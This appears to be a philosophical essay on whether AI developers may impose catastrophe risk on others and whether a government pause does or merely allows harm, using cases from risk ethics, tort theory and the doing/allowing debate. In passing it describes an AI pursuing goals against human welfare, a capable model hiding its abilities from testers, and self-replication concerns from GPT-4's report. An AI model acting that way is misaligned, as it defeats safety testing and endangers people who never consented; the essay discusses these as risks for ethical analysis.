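Smith suggests that risk has two meanings, one tied to probability and the other to what is normal. Roughly, a bullet is a normal result of pulling a trigger, however many revolvers were on the table, while a fatal fire isn't a normal result of making toast. That would explain why the housemate wrongs the sleeper even at odds we would ignore in a kitchen. If this distinction is right, what would explain an AI catastrophe matters more than how probable it is. Häggström argues that an AI far more capable than people may put its own goals ahead of human welfare unless somebody makes sure that it won't. A catastrophe of that kind would be a normal result in Smith's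 sense, like the bullet, whereas LeCun's view of this year's incidents makes them closer to faults in a toaster.

### Sharing the danger and the gains

Another possible limit is reciprocity. Drivers endanger one another to roughly the same degree, so perhaps none of them has much to complain about. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, built an account of accident law on this idea. On his account, whether one person owes another compensation depends on how much risk each imposed on the other and whether there was an excuse, not on whether the risky activity was good for society overall. Fletcher thought this protected individuals better than a utilitarian calculation would.

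Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident, but we can also use his idea to ask who may take a risk in the first place. AI companies impose similar dangers on each other, so Google DeepMind and Anthropic would each have a weak objection to the other's work. The farmer in Malawi imposes no comparable danger on either company, so by Fletcher's standard he has a strong objection to both.

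Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to care about reciprocity in itself. He argues that it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. The first consideration still counts against developers, because a company can stop training models, at some loss to itself, while the farmer cannot avoid the risk. Whether the second also counts against them depends on who receives the benefits.

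Developers run the same risk of death as everyone else, but this doesn't weaken other people's objections. If the housemate had first put the revolver to her own head, the sleeper would have no less to complain about. The shared risk is some evidence that developers sincerely think the gamble is worthwhile, and it gives them a reason to be careful. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, separates three roles that people can have in a risky project: they may be exposed to the risk, benefit from the project, or make the decision. A chief executive at a frontier company has all three. The farmer is exposed, may or may not benefit, and decides nothing. Since the chief executive also has far more to gain, his acceptance of the odds doesn't show that they are good for the farmer.

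Hansson's own answer to the paralysis problem, proposed in 2003, was that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Traffic is a reasonable example. Cars endanger a pedestrian who has never owned one, but they also bring her groceries and would take her to hospital, and speed limits protect her as they do everyone else. She can accept this system even though she never agreed to the risk from any particular car.

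This is the most promising limit for developers, because it gives weight to the chance that the people at risk will share the gains. Better medicine could reach almost everyone. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. He cites no survey, and Häggström made the opposite guess about the average person. Still, a low enough risk with large enough gains would plausibly be in most people's interest.

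Hansson's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. The system has to benefit each person exposed, and it might leave the old man with the failing heart better off but not the five-year-old girl. It also has to exist, and nobody has promised the farmer a share of anything. A developer could reply that nobody promised farmers in Malawi mobile phones either, and they got them through ordinary trade. But phone makers didn't ask them to accept a chance of dying in return. For now, developers seem to be proceeding in the hope that people will benefit, without rules that limit the risk or any arrangement for sharing the proceeds. Developers and governments could create both, and some level of risk might then become permissible without everyone's consent.

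### Two per cent, again and again

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In it he defined a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions, where answers exist. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

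Häggström treats the figure as a limit for AI policy. He takes Aaronson to mean that a less than 2% chance of extinction from continued development wouldn't be reason enough to halt it. He adds that Aaronson justifies the 2% by the hope that AI will save us from other dangers. The original post was about the value of knowledge, though it also asked whether AI might help with civilisation's other crises. Aaronson compared AI's risk with other dangers more directly in a second post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, where he also distinguished the risk he would accept from the risk he thought existed. His estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction also happened to be around 2%. He gave a similar or slightly higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". These figures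 are from 2023. He has since written, in a post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the least he could do was update, having failed to see as far ahead as they did.

Häggström won't reveal his own Faust parameter, except to say that it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He mainly warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent 2% chance of killing everyone, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 82% after ten releases and about 49% after 35, so humanity could be more likely extinct than alive even if every company kept each of its models within the limit.

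The assumption of independence makes a large difference to the total risk. If there is a 2% chance that all these models share a fatal flaw, and otherwise none of them is dangerous, the total risk stays at 2% however many are released. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because models built in similar ways are likely to be safe or unsafe for similar reasons. But later models will be more capable, so the risk per release may rise. Neither possibility justifies judging each release separately.

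Aaronson defined his parameter as the risk someone would accept once, for a single benefit, which avoids the problem of accumulating risk. Someone who wanted to keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases could allow each one a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, and would need some way of dividing the total among competing companies. Any risk threshold raises the same problem. The risk from one car journey may fall below the threshold while the combined risk from all the journeys past a pedestrian's door during her lifetime exceeds it, so it makes more sense to judge the traffic system than each trip.

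Calculating the odds also cannot settle whether one person may accept a risk on behalf of others. In the legend, Faust bargains with his own soul. Aaronson can decide what risk he would personally run to learn whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but his neighbour may not care about the hypothesis, and a catastrophe would kill them both.

### The summer of 1945

People have risked the whole planet at least once before. While designing the atomic bomb, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread and burn the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate on the project, was so alarmed that he told Robert Oppenheimer all work should stop if there was even the slightest chance of this, according to an account by the novelist Pearl Buck repeated in HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere*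 (2019).

Three physicists concluded that such a reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because the burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than it gained energy from the reactions. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their report. Häggström points to its last sentence, where they called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and experiments were lacking. The army had tested the bomb in July 1945 despite this uncertainty. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but Häggström's point is that the people in charge didn't know it. He compares this to the technical report that OpenAI published when it released GPT-4. In it, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, and called for further research.

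The physicists may have been more confident than Häggström suggests. The report is dated 1946, so nobody could have read its last sentence before the test, though the calculations were older. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the work had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible" and had settled the question. His earlier testimony to a Senate committee was a little weaker; according to Time, he said that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

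Oberdiek's account gives a reason to think that the test imposed a risk even if the atmosphere could never have caught fire. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he thinks we should describe risks using the evidence available, in a way we could justify to the people exposed. The physicists had respectable evidence to show people whose lives depended on it, including a calculation of how the air would lose heat and a reason to think it would always lose enough.

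AI developers have no check equivalent to the one made before the 1945 test. They test their models for dangerous abilities, but Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use, and that a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from the testers. He therefore thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. Anyone who takes risk seriously should find this demand fair, because whoever proposes to impose a risk should be the one to check how large it is. The 1945 test shows at most that people once went ahead after a fairly good check, so it doesn't show that going ahead without one is acceptable.

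### The risks of a pause

A pause could endanger people too, and some of the dangers would be new. Aaronson notes that restricting a technology takes force, and a state that threatened to bomb a foreign data centre to enforce a treaty would create a risk of war. People living near the data centre could object to that risk just as the sleeper objects to the revolver.

Other dangers already exist, and a pause might prolong them. Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century far above 2% even without AI, from nuclear war, runaway climate change or the collapse of ecosystems. He also cited the campaign against nuclear power as an example of a halt that went wrong. In the 1970s and 1980s, activists who were sure they were saving the world made nuclear plants so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which in his view helped cause today's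 climate crisis.

Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would halve that chance. A five-year pause would then add about a quarter of a percentage point to the risk from those dangers. If AI itself carries a 10% risk, the pause would lower the total risk by cutting that to anything below 9.75%. If AI carries a 0.38% risk, the pause would have to remove about two thirds of it. These numbers are invented, and AI might well make nuclear war more likely instead of less. But if the risk from AI is small, the dangers a pause prolongs could outweigh the safety it provides.

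It is less clear that they count in the same way. Imagine a tenant whose old boiler might poison her with carbon monoxide. An engineer offers to replace it with a new kind that would be safer if it worked but might blow up the whole street, and the council forbids him to install it until someone has tested it. If the old boiler kills her that winter, the council didn't create the danger, but it did stop the engineer from removing it. She would have had a complaint about that even if the neighbours were glad.

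## Does a pause harm people or only fail to help them?

Supporters of an AI pause can defend it much as the council could defend itself over the old boiler. If advanced AI kills someone, she dies of something that developers made. If a patient dies of heart failure during a pause, she dies of heart failure, and the worst anyone can say about the government is that it kept help from reaching her. The defence amounts to an argument with three premises:

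1. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
2. Developers who proceed with risky AI do harm.
3. A government that imposes a pause only allows harm.
4. So a pause is less objectionable than proceeding.

The conclusion follows only if the harms are of roughly similar size. Letting a stranger drown is worse than stepping on his foot, even though the first only allows harm and the second does it. A pause that resulted in far more deaths than it prevented could therefore be the more objectionable imposition even if all three premises were true.

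### Pushing the boulder

In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* (2012), the philosopher Fiona Woollard explains the first premise with two cases. In the first, you are driving two badly injured men down a mountain to hospital when you see a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, the other two will die. Most people think you may drive on. In the second, the boulder is blocking your road, and you can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down onto Charlie. Most people think you must not do that, although in both cases two men would live and one would die.

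Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by the sequence of events that leads to the harm. You do harm if you start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop a sequence that is independent of you, or if you remove an obstacle that was holding it back, which Foot called *enabling*. She connected this distinction with two sorts of rights. A person has a right not to be interfered with and perhaps a right to help, but interfering is usually harder to justify than withholding help.

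Warren Quinn (1989) asked instead what your most direct contribution to the harm was. If it was an action, you did the harm, and if it was a failure to act, you allowed it. When you drive past Charlie, your driving contributes to his death only because it explains why you didn't free him, so you allow his death. Quinn argued that the difference matters because if other people could kill Charlie whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his wishes would never decide what happens to his body, which would in effect belong to the community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument doesn't support the right against being harmed in particular, since a morality that gave special weight to rights over the upper half of the body would also give Charlie some say.

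Woollard tried to fill this gap in her 2015 book, *Doing and Allowing Harm*, by asking whether your behaviour is part of the sequence that leads to the harm or only a background condition for it. Pushing the boulder is part of the sequence, whereas failing to free Charlie is a background condition. But removing a protection that belongs to the victim counts as doing harm, so you would be doing harm if you knocked down a wall that Charlie had built above himself. Woollard argues that a person's body and belongings are really hers only if other people may not damage them and may not demand their use whenever that would help someone. The first protection rules out doing harm, and the second permits people to allow some harm. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of the book, objects that her account seems unable to handle some clear cases of doing harm.

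### Two drownings

James Rachels denied that the difference between harming and failing to help matters. In his example from 1975, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he applied this to famine, claiming that letting people die is just as bad as killing them.

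If Rachels is right, the first premise is false, and a government would be as responsible for each death from delay as a developer would be for each death from AI. This wouldn't show that a pause is wrong, because that would then depend on how many people would die with a pause and how many without one.

The two drownings prove less than Rachels thought. Shelly Kagan, a critic of the distinction, pointed out that a factor can matter in general without making a difference in every pair of cases. If the bath case alone showed that killing is no worse than letting die, the boulder case alone would show that it is worse. Quinn's reply is more useful for thinking about AI. He held that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when unjustified. The police need less justification than a neighbour to enter your home, yet an unjustified police break-in is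 at least as bad as a neighbour's. Smith and Jones had no justification, so comparing them can't show how much each would have needed. A legislator who votes for a pause does have a reason, and people dispute whether it is good enough.

Kagan's own challenge is harder to answer. He doubted that any account could both sort the cases as people ordinarily do and explain why the sorting matters. One simple proposal, for example, is that you merely allow a harm if it would have happened had you never existed. But suppose a king's younger brother has squandered his inheritance and begs for food, and the king refuses and his brother starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so the proposal wrongly implies that the king killed him. Philosophers have since produced more complicated accounts that avoid such mistakes, but the added complications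 make it harder to see why we should use these accounts to decide who lives.

In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan defends the distinction against several objections but suggests that the intuitions behind it may be less well grounded than one could wish. Suppose you must either kill one person or let two die. McMahan finds it hard to believe that how you act on one occasion could matter more than all the extra life lost if you refuse to kill. He has a point, but few people who find it compelling would push the boulder. A sensible conclusion is that the first premise is true but limited. Doing harm needs a stronger justification than allowing it, but a large enough difference in the amount of harm can provide one.

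### When the AI does the killing

In the kind of catastrophe Häggström fears, an AI system pursues goals that nobody meant to give it, perhaps long after its developers finished training it. Someone might say that the AI would be doing the harm and the developers would only have allowed it.

By Foot's test, the developers would have started the sequence, like a man who breeds a vicious dog and lets it loose in a playground. One could object that an AI might be more like a grown-up son than a dog, and parents don't kill the people their son murders. But unlike parents, developers design the AI, sell its services, and are warned from the start that it may kill everybody.

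Quinn's train case fits even better. You are on a train, hurrying to save some people from drowning, when you notice a man tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run so that you can reach the people drowning. Quinn thinks you kill the man even though you do nothing, because you intend the train to keep moving and its movement kills him. A company that sees its model behaving dangerously and leaves it running because the work is valuable is in much the same position, even if the work is medical research.

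The second premise is weaker if the killer is a person who misuses the AI. In that case the developer has supplied a weapon, which is closer to enabling harm than to doing it, though a shop that sells dynamite to anyone who asks still bears serious responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has more recently held that how the distinction applies to the designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that nobody has established yet.

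A developer who harms people by building an AI system does that harm, rather than merely allowing it, even if a rival would have built the same system. Howard-Snyder imagines a Gestapo officer, Franz, who tortures a man to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have tortured the man in the same way at the same time. Franz has still killed him. AI researchers' motives are nothing like Franz's, but the same point about causation applies to them.

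Whether someone intends a death is a separate question from whether they cause it or allow it. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed her, while a man can intentionally let a child drown in order to inherit a fortune. Many philosophers think it is worse to intend a death than to foresee it as a side effect, which is a central idea of the *doctrine of double effect*. But this doesn't distinguish AI risk from a pause, because developers don't intend a catastrophe and legislators who vote for a pause don't intend patients to die. The developers would be delighted if their system turned out to be harmless, as would the legislators if someone found the cure by another route.

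A developer may have a special responsibility for AI models it has already released. Suppose you put poison in someone's teapot this morning. You now have time to warn him or to save five strangers from drowning, but not both. Jason Hanna argues that you must warn him, although ordinarily you should save five people instead of one. If he is right, a developer that discovers one of its released models is dangerous should deal with that first, even if its engineers could save more lives by working on medicine.

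Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a broader objection. Almost everything anyone does will lead to somebody's death in the distant future, so if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, they argue, people should be as passive as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act increases somebody's risk beforehand. By this test, the stricter standard hardly applies to AI developers if LeCun is right about AI, but it still applies if Irving is right, because their work then greatly increases everyone's risk of being killed.

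The second premise needs one correction, because developers merely risk doing harm unless the catastrophe happens. A pause, however, might make some deaths nearly certain. A small chance of killing someone may be easier to justify than a near-certainty of letting someone die, so the probabilities matter as well as the kind of act.

### The doctor on the mountain road

The third premise is the least secure, because a government that enforces a pause stops other people from helping patients. Philosophers disagree about whether *preventing rescue*, which means stopping a third party from giving help that would otherwise have arrived, does harm.

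Imagine a climber lying near the top of a mountain with an infected wound. A doctor is driving up a public road with the only drug that can save her. Halfway there, the doctor changes her mind and goes home, and the climber dies.

The doctor has let the climber die. This may be very bad, especially if the rest of the drive was short, but she has withdrawn only her own help. On McMahan's account, removing a protection counts as letting someone die only if you provided it yourself and it either needs more effort from you or hasn't yet started to work. He imagines a man jumping from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up. If the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people, he lets the man die. If the man's enemy takes the net away instead, the enemy kills him.

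A company that pauses voluntarily is like the doctor who goes home. When Anthropic delayed training its next model, it withheld its own work, and any good the model might have done hadn't started. In *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, an interview with 3:16 AM, Woollard says she has a moral reason to run a marathon for a life-saving charity, but nobody is entitled to demand that she justify not running one. Patients might have a stronger objection if a company had promised them a treatment and other companies had stopped looking for one because of the promise. Otherwise the asymmetry argument works well for a voluntary halt, because the developer gives up a chance to save people in order to avoid risking killing them.

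Now suppose the doctor keeps going, but a man who dislikes traffic parks his tractor across the road. She can't get past, and the climber dies. Few people would accept the defence that the man didn't cause the infection or touch the climber.

Foot's test seems to imply that he only allowed the death, since he removed something that would have stopped the infection. By Quinn's test he did harm, because his most direct contribution was an action. Samuel Rickless sides with Foot and suggests that people judge such cases more harshly because the person responsible is malicious. But Woollard describes two cases without malice, in which a man needs a net to save his wife from another burning building. He may take back his own net, though this allows the person above it to die, but he may not take a net that belongs to that person, because then he does harm. His motive is the same in both cases,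 so malice can't explain the difference.

Other philosophers treat preventing rescue as a separate category. Matthew Hanser (1999) argues that it is morally equivalent to letting someone die if everything else is equal, but worse if what the victim needs doesn't belong to the person who keeps it from her. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place it between doing and allowing harm. They think a person should give up more to avoid preventing a rescue than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm. Barry and colleagues also found in surveys that ordinary people distinguish removing a barrier to harm from both doing and allowing harm.

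McMahan, Hanser and Woollard disagree about what to call these acts, but all three think it matters whose help it was. The man with the tractor owned neither the drug nor the doctor's time. Likewise, when a state bans AI development, it doesn't own the company's computers, and the cure it blocks isn't the state's to withhold. A government that only cancelled its own grants for AI research would be withdrawing its own help, as the doctor did. Whether governments may rely on the distinction at all is a further question. The third premise is therefore too simple, because a ban that carries prison sentences prevents rescue, while cancelling a grant may only allow harm.

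The doctor already has the drug in her car, whereas nobody has yet invented the cures that AI might bring. It is therefore much less certain that a ban would prevent any rescue, and nobody can say who would have been rescued. But if the cures were really coming, the ban would still prevent rescues. A law that had stopped anyone from discovering insulin would have kept help from people with diabetes, even though legislators could not have known it.

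### "A form of murder"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claims that any slowdown of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives that AI could, just as theoretically, end.

Taken literally, the accusation would make the man with the tractor a murderer even if he didn't know anyone was on the mountain. If "any deceleration" includes a company's own decision to slow down, Amodei would be guilty too. A more charitable version is that people who forcibly prevent a rescue, knowing that someone will die, are responsible for her death in the way a killer is. Andreessen gives no argument for this, but the philosopher Jessica Flanigan does, in a chapter of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) about governments that forbid patients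 to buy unapproved drugs.

One of her examples is Abigail Burroughs, who died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. Her oncologist had suggested an unapproved drug, cetuximab, but it was available only in trials for colon cancer. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for cancers like hers. The drug might not have saved her, but the rules kept her from trying it.

Flanigan accepts that killing is worse than letting die. She thinks this counts against regulators, because killing is worse when the killer violates someone's right not to be interfered with and is responsible for doing so. She argues that regulators meet both conditions, since they violate patients' rights to preserve their own lives and know that some patients will die waiting. When an agency announces that a new drug will save thousands of years of life annually, it is also admitting how many years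 of life patients lost while waiting for approval. Flanigan compares this to a government that seizes and rations food until people starve. She holds that the officials killed those people, even if they didn't want anyone to die, because they stopped them from buying food from willing sellers.

Flanigan also has a reply to the objection that unapproved drugs kill people too. Six dying patients ask a man called Mark to bring them a risky drug that is expected to cure one of them and kill another. He tells them everything he knows about it. Flanigan argues that if he delivers the drug and it kills Patty, he hasn't violated her rights, because she agreed to the risk. But if an official called Gloria delays him and all six die, Gloria has killed Peter, whom the drug would have cured and who never agreed to the delay. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), Flanigan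 adds that approval rules harm patients by discouraging companies from developing drugs at all. An AI ban might do something closer to this, since it would stop companies from building the systems that might find the cures.

Jonathan Anomaly, in a review of the book, doubts that this amounts to killing, because under any set of rules some people live who would otherwise have died, and others die who would otherwise have lived. If enforcing drug regulations kills patients, enforcing building codes and traffic laws presumably kills people too. This is a good reason to avoid calling this killing, but it doesn't answer Peter's objection. Peter was stopped from making a private agreement with a willing doctor, unlike someone who dies in an ambulance stuck at a badly planned junction.

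The more important difference between Mark's drug and AI is who bears the danger. The drug could kill only the people who had asked for it. When a treatment endangers other people, Flanigan supports regulating it. Anomaly reports that she would restrict antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria that can kill people who never took the drugs, and would require vaccination for a similar reason. Cato Unbound's *Autonomy without Warrant; Information without Guidance* (2017), a reply to Flanigan, calls this inconsistent, arguing that someone who puts patients' autonomy first can't also let harm to others limit it. But Flanigan's positions are compatible, because a patient's right to decide what happens to her own body doesn't extend to other people's bodies.

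Flanigan's case against Gloria also depends on Mark being permitted to deliver the drug. She compares him to a company that runs mountain biking tours and maintains its equipment properly. If the company neglected its bikes, she writes, someone could rightly intervene on behalf of the customers. So one can accept her whole argument about drug regulators and still support a ban on AI development, if developers are not permitted to impose the risk.

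### The slope above the village

In another version of the mountain road case, a warden blocks the doctor as she drives up with the drug. The road crosses a slope of loose rock above a village, and her vehicle may bring the rock down on the houses. The climber dies, as she did when the man blocked the road with his tractor.

The climber has lost just as much, but her objection to the warden is much weaker. Suppose a surgeon is about to save your life with a kidney he plans to take from an unwilling stranger, and the police stop him. The police have prevented your rescue, but you had no claim to the stranger's kidney. Similarly, the climber has a claim to receive help from a willing doctor, but only help that the doctor is permitted to give. If driving across the slope would wrong the villagers, the warden hasn't taken anything the climber had a claim to.

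This is the best answer to Andreessen. A ban does prevent rescue, but patients can complain of it only if developers were permitted to attempt the rescue in that way. The asymmetry argument therefore depends less on its third premise, and more on its second, than it first appeared to.

The answer doesn't work when the risk is small enough. Ambulances endanger pedestrians by running red lights, but it would be wrong to block an ambulance for that reason. So the climber's claim must fail only above some level of risk.

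That level depends on the climber's chance of being saved and on how much worse killing is than letting die. For a rough calculation, suppose the climber will certainly die without the drug, the doctor has a 20% chance of saving her, and one would have to save ten lives to justify killing one person. Then the doctor may expose a villager to at most a 2% chance of death (20% divided by ten). If one would have to save a hundred lives, the limit falls to 0.2%. If killing is no worse than letting die, as Rachels held, it rises to 20%.

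For a patient with a 20% chance of a cure from AI, a risk limit of 2% would rule out development at Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, but not at the 0.38% from the large forecasting study. A limit of 0.2% would rule it out at both. A limit of 20% would allow it at 0.38%, and also at Hubinger's estimate unless the true risk were about twice his minimum. Nobody knows the right ratio. Most people wouldn't crush Charlie to save two men, which suggests that it is more than two, and the ambulance example suggests that it isn't infinite. The calculation also compares one patient with one villager, so it ignores how many there are of each. And it counts the whole risk from AI, although a government can justify a pause only by the part of the risk that the pause would remove.

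In the last version of the story, the climber herself is lying below the loose rock, so the doctor's journey might kill her as well as the villagers. This hardly weakens her objection to the warden if she is dying anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rock falls and kills her before the drug can help. Her chance of survival is then 18% instead of 20% if the doctor drives on, but zero if the warden stops the doctor, so she would still want the doctor to come.

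A second climber, lying beside her with a sprained ankle, would recover without any help. The journey would get him only some painkillers, at a 10% risk of being crushed, so the warden does him a favour. With AI development, the old man with the failing heart is in the first climber's position, and the healthy five-year-old girl is in something like the second's.

So if the dying climber understands the danger and accepts it, the warden can't justify closing the road as being for her own good. She may take that risk with her own life, as Flanigan's patients may with theirs. His justification has to be the danger to people who haven't accepted it.

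The warden also has to close no more roads than that danger requires. If he also blocked a second road that the doctor could have taken, well away from the slope, he would have no better excuse than the man with the tractor. The same objection would apply to a ban broad enough to stop AI systems that search for drugs and endanger nobody. The patients those systems would have saved could fairly complain that the government had kept help from them for no good reason.

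## Is there a neutral default?

Anyone who says that a ban keeps help from patients is comparing it with a baseline in which help was coming. People who choose other baselines can agree on the facts and still describe the same ban differently.

Suppose a firm has given its receptionist a £1,000 bonus every Christmas for ten years, and this year it pays her only her wages. She says the firm has cost her £1,000. The directors say they have merely stopped giving her a present. There are at least four baselines they might be using:

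1. *The world as it is today.* Her bank balance is no lower than it was yesterday, so she has lost nothing.
2. *The world as it would go without intervention.* Had the directors left the arrangement alone, she would have another £1,000, so they have made her worse off.
3. *The world without the agent.* Had the firm never existed, she might have had no job, so she is probably better off because of it.
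4. *What people are entitled to.* If her contract promises a bonus, the firm has taken £1,000 from her. If it doesn't, the firm has withheld a gift.

The description of a pause changes in the same way. In the table, a government stops developers from developing more capable AI for five years, and the person affected is the old man with the failing heart.

| Baseline | What it compares the pause with | What the pause does to him |
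|---|---|---|
| The world as it is today | AI and medicine at their present level | Nothing: he keeps the treatment he has |
| The world without intervention | Five more years of AI development | Costs him any cure AI would have brought, and spares him any danger |
| The world without the agent | No government | Unclear: nobody would forbid the work, but there might be no companies to do it |
| What people are entitled to | Whatever he can rightfully claim | Wrongs him if developers had a right to offer him the cure; otherwise withholds something he had no claim to |

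Each of the first three baselines gives absurd answers in some cases. A thief who intercepts a worker's pay leaves her no poorer than she was the day before. If the police start patrolling a street that a burglar robs every week, he is worse off than he would otherwise have been, but he has no grounds for complaint. A lifeguard who saves a man from drowning and then steals his watch still leaves him better off than if there had been no lifeguard.

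Entitlement gets all these cases right, which makes it the best baseline for deciding who has a complaint. But it isn't neutral. People who disagree about a pause usually disagree about whether developers are entitled to take the risk, and this baseline can't settle that question because applying it requires already knowing the answer.

### Today's technology or today's progress

People who want to keep the status quo also have to say which part of it they mean. Suppose a passenger pulls the emergency cord on a train going 100 miles an hour. He can say that he kept the train roughly where it was, but the driver, who hadn't touched the controls, can say that she was the one leaving things alone.

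AI is already advancing, so the status quo could mean either today's technology, which a pause would preserve, or today's rate of progress, which proceeding would preserve. Developers can therefore accurately accuse the government of interfering with a working industry, and their critics can accurately accuse them of transforming a world that other people live in. If progress is speeding up, even holding it to last year's rate would require intervention.

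Even a patient who counts on today's rate of medical progress wouldn't lose all of it in a pause on frontier AI. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that young people can expect decades of medical progress without superintelligence. Hospitals, drug companies and existing AI systems would keep working, so patients would lose only what more capable AI would have added, which might be very little or nearly everything.

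### A legislature that does nothing

In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks *status quo neutrality*, which treats what people now own and may legally do as a neutral baseline and changes to it as partisan. On this view, a legislature that passes no AI law may seem to have stayed out of the dispute. But the law created much of the status quo. Sunstein credits the New Deal with recognising that ownership rights are products of government, and he concludes that a government needs a reason for keeping them as well as for changing them. According to a review of the book, it follows that nobody can sensibly call it mere inaction when a legislature fails to protect a citizen from violence or pollution.

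AI companies rely on the law to enforce their contracts, protect their ownership of computers and limit the liability of the shareholders who fund them. Suppose a woman believes that a company's next model will kill her children, so she chains herself to the gates of its data centre. If the police cut the chain and a court fines her for trespass, the government has taken the company's side, though it may be right to do so.

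In *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, his 1994 review of Sunstein's book, Robert Bennett objects that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a reason. He also notes that Sunstein himself defends private property, partly because settled expectations let people plan and give them some independence from "the whim of the state". If officials had to justify every entitlement afresh, nobody could rely on them.

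This criticism is fair, but it doesn't refute Sunstein's main point. Stability is a reason for leaving things alone, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Developers also aren't the only people with settled expectations. A farmer in Malawi expected that AI wouldn't kill him, just as an investor expected that the law would let her build a data centre.

Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule went further in a 2005 article on the death penalty, which the philosopher Adam Hosein sets out and criticises in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*. They suppose that each execution deters 18 murders. A government can choose policies with or without the death penalty, but it acts either way, since it has to arrest, try and punish people. If it leaves the death penalty out, it knows that more people will die, and Sunstein and Vermeule hold that it can't excuse those deaths as something it merely failed to prevent.

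If they are right, a government that pauses AI can't say it only failed to help the patients who die waiting, and a government that lets AI companies carry on can't say that any killing was the companies' doing. Each government would have chosen a package of policies, and one would have to compare the packages by the deaths and other losses each leads to.

Hosein accepts that governments are always acting, but denies that this matters. If your car mounts the pavement, you have to turn the wheel to avoid killing a pedestrian. Turning the wheel is an action, but you would do harm only by failing to turn it. He also denies that a government has killed everyone who would have lived under another policy. He imagines accidentally tripping a woman at an airport. She misses her flight, and someone murders her while she waits for the next one. He didn't kill her, even though she would have lived if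 he hadn't tripped her.

Hosein's argument could be used against a pause. A government that lets a company build AI doesn't thereby kill the people its AI kills, because the company's own choice comes between the policy and the deaths. A government that enforces a pause sends the police to stop people from helping patients. So if one compares only the government's two options, the distinction between doing and allowing seems to favour letting the companies carry on, but only if they had a right to take the risk. Patients, like the climber on the mountain, have no claim to a rescue that would wrong somebody else.

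Hosein also considers the objection that governments make people defenceless. If someone ties your hands and an attacker then breaks your legs, whoever tied your hands is partly to blame. The police who cut the woman's chain have, in a sense, tied her hands. Hosein replies that a government may fairly stop people from enforcing their own rights when this makes everyone more secure. That is a good answer for burglary, because the police usually deal with burglars better than vigilantes would, but a poor one for a danger from which the government offers no protection. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) found in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing AI regulation dealt with matters such as privacy and consumer safety, not extinction.

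A government that has encouraged AI companies may owe people even more protection, but there are limits on how it may protect them. In another of Hosein's examples, you have given a villain the harpoon that punctures five people's raft. You have an especially strong duty to save them, but you still may not reach them by running over a man lying in the road. Likewise, a government that helped to start a dangerous AI project couldn't make up for it by bombing a data centre with people inside.

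### Surgery or roulette

Bostrom prefers surgery to Russian roulette as an analogy for AI because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas "the baseline is not safe" for people who decline to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and without superintelligence humanity would still face dangers such as war and new bioweapons. The patient in his analogy has advanced coronary artery disease. Without a bypass she can expect to live some months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health.

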